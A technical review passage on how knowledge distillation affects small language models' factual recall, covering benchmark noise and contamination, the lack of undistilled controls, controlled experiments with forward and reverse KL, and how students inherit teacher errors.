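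These small-model results predate *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026. The new version drops questions that no longer separated models because they had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. A student model tested on version 1.1 could look worse than Qwen3.5 4B in the table above simply because the questions were harder.

### Scores close to zero

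Gemma 3 1B scored 2.2% on SimpleQA, or about 95 correct answers if Google used all 4,326 questions, with a 95% interval of about 1.8% to 2.7%. The older Gemma 2 2B scored 2.8%, or about 26 more correct answers. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference could be due to chance. On SimpleQA Verified, which has only 1,000 questions, a score of 2.2% would mean 22 correct answers and a wider interval of about 1.5% to 3.3%.

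Lucky guesses and grading errors, as well as sampling, add noise to a score as low as Gemma 3 1B's 2.2% on SimpleQA. Suppose a third of the questions asked for a year, and a student with no relevant knowledge picked at random from 30 plausible years. Lucky guesses would add about 1.1 points, half of Gemma 3 1B's score. The correct-or-wrong grader that Feng and colleagues tested accepted 2.7% of wrong answers, so with that grader a student that got every question wrong would outscore Gemma 3 1B. SimpleQA's own grader may make fewer mistakes on such short references, but accepting even 0.5% of wrong answers would account for almost a quarter of the 2.2%.

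An easier test separates small student models better. Gemma 3 1B and 4B are 26 points apart on TriviaQA but less than 2 points apart on SimpleQA. Part of that difference may come from using different prompts and from testing base models on one set and finished models on the other, but most of it is probably due to the difficulty of SimpleQA's questions. An evaluator comparing two small students could use TriviaQA or Natural Questions to measure accuracy and SimpleQA to measure how the models behave on questions they can't answer.

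### Prompts and leaked questions

Small differences in TriviaQA scores also call for caution, because test software varies. Kamath and colleagues report 65.8 for Gemma 3 4B and 78.2 for the 12B model, while Liu and colleagues got 64.0 and 78.8. Both teams put five examples in the prompt, but they may have used different examples, different rules for matching answers or different cutoffs for responses, any of which could explain the differences. Google's table of settings lists the metric only as "accuracy". Gemma 3 4B leads Ministral 3 3B by 4.8 points with Liu and colleagues' figure for Gemma and by 6.6 with Kamath and colleagues', so a gap of one or two points between scores from different companies is very weak evidence that one model is better.

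Older tests are also more likely to have leaked into training data. TriviaQA dates from 2017 and Natural Questions from 2019, and copies of both are widely available online. If a question and its answer appear in the training text, a correct response may show only that the model memorised the test. Kamath and colleagues removed test questions from Gemma 3's training data but warn that some risk of contamination always remains. Newer tests can leak too. Epoch AI suspects that one large model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, was trained on SimpleQA Verified questions.

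Distillation can also leak test answers into the student's training text. Even if a developer filters that text carefully, a teacher that has memorised the test may pass on the answers when it writes responses on the same subjects. A filter that searches for the test's exact wording probably wouldn't catch them.

Comparing scores on public and private questions is one way to check whether publication has inflated them. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private. When it launched version 1.1, it compared index scores on the two parts across 86 models. The correlation was 0.991, and scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions, where leaked answers would have raised them. This is good evidence that publication hasn't inflated scores in general. An average over 86 models could still hide one that had trained on the public part, so a developer's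 own student model needs a separate comparison.

### The missing control

Even with a clean, precise score, readers can't measure the effect of distillation unless they can compare it with the score of an undistilled control, and neither Mistral AI nor Google published one. Both compared teachers instead. At Mistral AI, Liu and colleagues found that Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher for pre-training the 14B student than the stronger Mistral Medium 3. At Google, Kamath and colleagues found that a small teacher worked better in short training runs and a large one in long runs, but they measured how well the student predicted text, not whether it answered questions correctly.

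The closest thing to a control is Liu and colleagues' remark that training with only the distillation loss, which uses the teacher's probabilities, worked better than any mixture they tried of that loss and the ordinary next-token loss. They give no scores for the mixtures and don't say whether any of them left the teacher out completely. Ministral 3 3B's 59.2 on TriviaQA could therefore be higher or lower than the same pruned network would have scored if trained on the same text without a teacher.

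## Controlled experiments on what distillation does to factual recall

Researchers need to train two copies of the same model to measure how a teacher affects a student's recall. Both copies start from the same parameters, train on the same text and answer the same questions afterwards, but only one learns from a teacher. The other is the undistilled control, which Mistral AI and Google didn't publish. *Distillation Traps and Guards* compares a student with its own earlier version, which doesn't isolate the teacher's effect because further training changes recall even without a teacher.

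### The same student with and without a teacher

He and colleagues used OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers also release the training text and partly trained versions. The student, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on another 60 billion tokens of web pages, Wikipedia articles, scientific papers, mathematics and instructions. This stage, called mid-training, comes between pre-training on a very large body of text and post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions.

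The control was trained on the text loss alone (α = 0), while the distilled students were trained with equal weight on the text loss and the teacher loss (α = 0.5). Their teacher had seven billion parameters and had already been post-trained. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Starting model | Control | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.5 | 56.7 | 53.9 | 53.1 | 75.8 |
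| Natural Questions | 21.0 | 25.5 | 24.7 | 24.1 | 38.1 |
| SimpleQA | 8.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 10.6 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 26.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 | 50.1 | 61.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.2 | 40.4 | 57.8 | 62.1 | 79.2 |

Distillation with forward KL raised the student's MMLU score by about 6 points but lowered its TriviaQA score by almost 3.

The starting model helps explain the conflict. It could already answer more than half of the TriviaQA questions, but its MMLU score was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Much of the later MMLU gain probably came from learning to handle multiple-choice questions, which a post-trained teacher does well, rather than from learning new facts.

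Both distilled students recalled slightly more facts after mid-training, but they improved less than a control trained on the same text without a teacher. On TriviaQA, the control gained 4.2 points, the forward KL student 1.4 and the reverse KL student 0.6. Without the control, a before-and-after comparison would have suggested that distillation slightly improved recall.

The control's lead on TriviaQA was statistically significant, but its smaller leads on Natural Questions and SimpleQA were not. The significance test resamples questions, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary if He and colleagues repeated the training. All the distilled students are also compared with the same control, so a control that scored high by chance would make them all look worse.

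The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, though, because it also appeared in a second model family. He and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 student with a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher and compared it with a separate control. The results were noisier, but ordinary distillation again improved reasoning and worsened recall.

### Why an unsure teacher slows the learning of facts

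The teacher knew far more facts than the student, so ignorance can't explain the slower learning. He and colleagues trace it to the teacher's uncertainty, which they measure by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{v} \pi_T(v)\,\log \pi_T(v)$$

Entropy is zero when the teacher gives all its probability to one token, and it grows as the probability spreads out. In the bridge example, the teacher that gave 0.50 to 1932, 0.49 to 1934 and 0.01 to 1066 has an entropy of 0.74. If it had given 0.98 to one year and 0.01 to each of the others, its entropy would be 0.11.

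The teachers had lower entropy on mathematics and instructions than on web pages, Wikipedia and scientific papers. They were less likely to rank the actual next token first when their entropy was high, and this held in every kind of text.

He and colleagues then sorted factual questions into five equal groups by the teacher's entropy at the start of the answer. After pre-training without a teacher, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the lowest-entropy group and 5% of those in the highest-entropy group. Most of the facts left to learn in mid-training were therefore ones for which the teacher's entropy was high.

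A short calculation shows why this matters. Write $s$ for the student's probability of the correct token and $t$ for the teacher's. The text loss raises the correct token's score in proportion to $1 - s$, the probability still missing. With forward KL in the mixture and a temperature of 1, the signal becomes

$$(1-\alpha)(1-s) + \alpha(t-s) = (1-s) - \alpha(1-t)$$

The probability the teacher gives to wrong answers, $1 - t$, reduces the learning signal. Suppose the text gives the correct year, the student's probability for it is 0.10, the teacher's is 0.30, and α is 0.5. The signal is 0.90 from the text alone and 0.55 with the teacher. With the teacher, the signal falls to zero and learning stops when the student's probability reaches 0.65, whereas training on the text alone would keep raising it towards 1.

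He and colleagues trained at a temperature of 2, which doubles the weight of the teacher's part, so a confident teacher can strengthen the signal beyond what the text alone provides. For the facts with the highest entropy, the measured signal was only about half as strong as with text alone, which is the strength that remains at α = 0.5 when the teacher contributes nothing.

### Other stages of training

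The result reversed in pre-training. He and colleagues trained new students from random parameters on 100 billion tokens from the same mixture of text, and moderate forward KL improved both recall and reasoning. A new student still has to learn the easy facts, and forward KL beat the control on the two groups of facts with the lowest teacher entropy. Reverse KL did worse than the control on all five groups.

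He and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on what the student already knows, since the text was the same. Their measurements fit this conclusion, but the two stages also differed in other settings. The peak learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was about five times higher in pre-training.

Post-training narrowed the gap again, although it involved no further distillation. The control's TriviaQA score fell from 56.7 to 53.3, and the forward KL student's from 53.9 to 51.9. The score of a student with a 13-billion-parameter teacher barely fell, ending at 54.1, slightly above the control's. An evaluator who tested only the finished models might therefore find no harm to recall from distillation, partly because the control's score had fallen more during post-training.

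He and colleagues used these findings to develop Switch Distillation. In each batch, the method applies reverse KL to the 20% of tokens on which the teacher has the lowest entropy and trains the student on the text alone for the rest. With the seven-billion-parameter teacher, the student scored 54.9 on TriviaQA, 51.6 on MMLU and 69.7 on GSM8K after mid-training. The TriviaQA score recovers about a third of the points lost with forward KL. After post-training, the student scored 53.6 on TriviaQA, level with the control.

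The choice of tokens affects reasoning more than factual recall. When He and colleagues picked the 20% at random, the average reasoning score fell by 6.5 points and average recall by 0.8. Replacing the teacher's probabilities on the chosen tokens with its single top choice raised average recall to 30.6, just above the control's 30.3, but lowered the reasoning score by 6.4 points.

### Random tables as facts

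Reference answers to real-world questions are imperfect, and a student model may already know some of the answers. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang avoid both problems by inventing the facts. They made 25 lookup tables, each assigning a random digit to every pair of digits. A question names a table and gives two four-digit numbers, and the model looks up each pair of digits in turn. For example, table 3 turns 1234 and 5678 into 9025.

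No rule connects the entries, so a model can answer only if it has learned them, and a random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct. The table is the reference, so the reference can't be ambiguous or out of date. Exact-match scoring is also fair, because each answer has only one correct form.

The starting student learned 20 of the tables. The teacher was a copy of that student with extra training on the other five, and it answered every question about them correctly. Tang and Yang then distilled the teacher into the starting student on problems that used the five new tables. They varied the KL direction and which model generated the training text.

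| KL direction | Writer of the text | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | Student | 10.95% | 32.95% |
| Forward | Student | 54.10% | 94.10% |
| Forward | Teacher | 54.05% | 93.00% |

The results depended heavily on the KL direction and hardly at all on whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. The title's claim about on-policy distillation is therefore about reverse KL, which practitioners usually pair with the student's own text. As a control, Tang and Yang also used an unchanged copy of the starting student as the teacher. Under reverse KL, these students answered only 0.03% of the questions about the new tables, averaged over four models, so extra practice alone taught them almost nothing.

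Distillation with reverse KL did transfer skills. Another teacher had learned only the original 20 tables but could combine lookups in branching calculations, which the student had never learned to do. After distillation, students solved 79% of calculations with unfamiliar branching patterns, compared with under 1% for the control.

The errors resemble the details that small models hallucinate in ordinary language. The Qwen student that wrote 0135 instead of 8135 was working through seven lookups, each using the previous result. It carried each result forward and marked its final answer correctly, so a reader without the tables would have no reason to doubt any line.

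The scoring is also strict, since that example counts as wrong even though three of its four digits are right. If errors in the digits are independent, a student that scores 10.95% on four-digit answers gets about 58% of single digits right, since 0.58⁴ is about 0.11. By the same calculation, a score of 54.10% corresponds to about 86%. The reverse KL student may therefore have learned a good share of the entries, in which case "not new knowledge" is too strong. Or it may have learned one table fairly well and the others hardly at all. Scoring each digit separately for each table would show which.

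Tang and Yang also tested real facts, using 809 questions about 2026, which is later than Qwen3-4B's training data. Before distillation, the student answered 11.25% correctly. They made the teacher by training a copy of the student directly on the questions and answers, and it scored 84.55%. They then distilled this teacher into the original student with reverse KL on the same questions, and the student scored 9.64%. The student had enough capacity for the facts, since it and the teacher began as the same model. They didn't try forward KL on these questions, which leaves open whether it would have worked.

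Because the teacher and student are the same size, differences in size can't affect the results. In ordinary distillation, the student is smaller and may lack the capacity to store the teacher's facts. Tang and Yang also used a single random seed, so the exact percentages could change if they repeated the training, but the gap between 11% and 54% is unlikely to disappear because it is wide and a second model family showed a similar one.

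### How the KL direction changes the learning signal

The learning signal for a token $v$ follows from the KL formulas. At a temperature of 1, forward KL changes the token's score in proportion to

$$\pi_T(v) - \pi_S(v)$$

and reverse KL in proportion to

$$\pi_S(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)} + D_{\text{reverse}}\right]$$

The reverse KL signal contains the student's probability as a factor. If the student assigns the correct answer a probability near zero, the signal is close to zero however high the teacher's probability is. The table shows both signals for the correct digit when the teacher's probability for it is 99%.

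| Student before the update | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% on the correct digit, 99.1% on one wrong digit | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10% on every digit | 0.89 | 0.61 |

The reverse KL signal is about 70 times weaker than the forward KL signal when the student is confidently wrong, but the two are fairly close in strength when the student is highly uncertain.

Tang and Yang attribute their result to the first case, in which a student that doesn't know a fact assigns negligible probability to the correct answer. But they also report that, during reverse KL training, the student spreads its probability over digits it can't tell apart, which is closer to the second case. The probability a student assigns to the correct answer is probably part of why the students learned so little, but it doesn't fully explain it.

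In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanism by intervening on it. They trained teachers to make a specific mistake, ending a list one item early about a fifth of the time. Students almost never made this mistake before distillation, and reverse KL didn't pass it on in a short run. The researchers then enlarged the reverse KL signal to the size of the forward KL signal, but only at the point in the list where the mistake occurs, and the students picked up the mistake in every run. The size of the signal therefore matters, although the formula failed to predict how quickly the students would learn.

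### Studies in which distillation helped

Other controlled comparisons found that distillation preserved or improved accuracy. Datta, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Model Compression in LLMs*, gave models a passage and asked questions about it. A distilled student with three billion parameters matched 64.09% of *SQuAD* answers exactly, while its seven-billion-parameter teacher matched 62.51%. Models of the student's size that received ordinary fine-tuning without a teacher generally did worse than the distilled ones.

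A lead of one or two points is small compared with the effect of the prompt. In a second model family, adding one worked example to the prompt cut the teacher's exact-match score on *SQuAD* from 59.78% to 43.23%. Its ROUGE-L score fell by only about four points, so many of the lost answers probably differed from the reference only in wording.

Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, added a teacher loss to ordinary fine-tuning and tested the students on news summaries. They argue that a teacher's probabilities discourage overconfidence because they leave room for more than one continuation. For Llama 2 7B on short BBC summaries, the score from a classifier that checks whether the article supports the summary was 76.2% with the strongest teacher loss and 73.8% without a teacher. A second score, based on how the model divides its attention between the article and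 its own text, fell from 91.2% to 89.7%, a change within the variation between training settings. For Qwen 2.5 7B, both scores rose by one to two points.

In the study of questions about a Samsung television, the student model hallucinated less after distillation, but the difference could be due to chance. A student trained on its own corrected text did about as well as one trained on GPT-4o's. *Self-Training for the Win!* (2025), a blog post about that study, suggests exposure bias as the explanation. A student trained only on another model's text has to continue from its own text when it generates an answer, and training on its own corrected text reduces that mismatch.

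In all three studies, the prompt contained the information the student needed. The student had to find it, copy it and avoid adding to it, a skill that depends little on stored facts. The experiment by He and colleagues best tests this explanation because it includes tasks with and without the information supplied. On DROP, which requires reasoning about a supplied passage, the forward KL student scored 41.9 and the control 29.8. On TriviaQA, which tested recall, the same student scored below the control. Supplying the passage was enough to turn a loss into a large gain, with the same teacher, training text and student.

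The task therefore explains most of the disagreement, though probably not all. DROP also requires arithmetic, which distillation improved anyway. Datta and colleagues trained their students on the same kind of question they later tested, while He and colleagues trained on general text. A controlled study that distilled students on closed-book questions with forward KL might also find improved recall. The results with random tables suggest that it would, if the student had enough capacity to store the facts.

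### Separating inherited errors from new ones

An evaluator can't tell from a lower score whether the student copied the teacher's mistakes or made its own. The evaluator can instead put the same questions to the teacher, the student and the undistilled control, then sort the answers by whether the teacher was right. When the teacher and another model are both wrong, the evaluator also checks whether they gave the same wrong answer. The counts below are invented and assume that the teacher answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly.

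| | Student | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher right, model right | 330 | 350 |
| Teacher right, model wrong | 270 | 250 |
| Teacher wrong, model right | 20 | 30 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 290 | 330 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 90 | 40 |

The student gives 650 wrong answers, and the teacher is also wrong on 380 of those questions. The control, which never had a teacher, is wrong on 370 of these questions too, so some of the errors the student shares with its teacher reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than inheritance.

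Identical wrong answers, such as the teacher and student both giving 1934 as the year a bridge opened, are better evidence of copying. The student shares 90 wrong answers with the teacher, but the control shares 40, perhaps because the control and the teacher both trained on a website with the wrong date. Distillation therefore probably passed on about 50 errors, or 8% of the student's total.

The evaluator can also compare the student and control question by question. Suppose the control alone is right on 80 questions and the student alone is right on 50. The exact paired test gives a p-value of about 0.01, so distillation very likely lowered accuracy. Suppose the teacher is right on 60 of the 80 questions that only the control answers correctly. The student can't have copied its errors on those 60 from the teacher. On the other 20, the student repeats the teacher's wrong answer 12 times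 and gives a different wrong answer 8 times. In this example, most of the damage would come from facts the student failed to learn, as in the OLMo 2 experiment, rather than from copied mistakes.

The evaluator should normalise the wrong answers before comparing them. The comparison is most informative for questions with many possible wrong answers. *Knowledge Distillation from Internal Representations* (2019) gives counts for the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The teacher was right on 36,967 pairs, and a student trained on its probabilities made new errors on 1,566 of those. But the task has only two possible answers, so teacher and student automatically agree whenever both are wrong.

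### Evidence that teachers pass on errors

Few experiments have traced teacher errors into students on closed questions, but work on other tasks shows that students can pick up their teachers' mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) tested models that classify sprays of particles in physics experiments. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. But *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) found that students also corrected some of the teacher's errors and made new ones.

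The closest evidence from text generation comes from translation. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) found that students hallucinated more often than models of the same size trained on the original data. The students also reproduced more memorised text, although they had seen only the teacher's translations, not the original ones.

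The experiments with deliberately faulty teachers show that forward KL transfers mistakes as readily as facts. Li and colleagues found that 42 training steps with forward KL raised the students' rate of ending lists early by 13 to 23 points, bringing it close to the teacher's rate, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points. A developer who chooses forward KL to improve recall should therefore expect it to pass on more of the teacher's factual errors, since neither formula distinguishes errors from facts.

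Reverse KL only delayed some of the errors. In runs five times as long, three of eight Qwen students picked up the mistake. When a Qwen student already made the mistake in as little as 0.11% of its responses, reverse KL raised that rate to at least half the teacher's within the shorter run. This suggests that a student already slightly inclined to give the teacher's wrong factual answer could adopt it quickly, though nobody has tested that with questions about names or dates.

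In another of these tests, the teacher sometimes wrote a false ten-token product identifier. Students trained with forward KL learned to invent identifiers in place of the real ones, but did not learn to reproduce the teacher's false one. The table of counts would list such an error under "different answers", so the excess of identical wrong answers may underestimate what the student learned from its teacher.

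Most tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token, and this can also hide inherited errors. Qwen students gave almost perfect lists under greedy decoding but made the teacher's mistake in about a fifth of sampled responses. Evaluators looking for inherited errors should therefore sample several responses to each question.

### When the student loses the teacher's doubt

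Sampling also helps reveal errors that begin as uncertainty. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) trained copies of DistilGPT2, a very small model, on biomedical answers from GPT-2. Each student learned from one sampled response per question. The students' own responses varied less than the teacher's, because a single response doesn't include the teacher's other possible answers. However, in a separate experiment with the teacher's responses held fixed, the students varied slightly more than the teacher.

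Cui and Pei's simplest remedy is to sample several responses from the teacher and train on all of them. The average similarity between the students' answers and the reference rose from 0.319 with one response per question to 0.353 with five. Combining the responses in other ways raised it to 0.365. They describe this as less hallucination, but the measure compares the general meaning of two texts. An answer with the wrong year could easily score as high as one with the right year, so the method still needs to be tested on closed questions.

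The loss of uncertainty can also mislead an evaluator who is sorting errors. If the bridge opened in 1932, the teacher that only just preferred 1932 to 1934 answers correctly under greedy decoding. But if the sampled training response contains "1934", the student may learn that year and state it every time. The table of counts then records "teacher right, model wrong", and the error looks new. If the evaluator samples the teacher's answer 20 times, "1934" will probably appear in about half of the answers.
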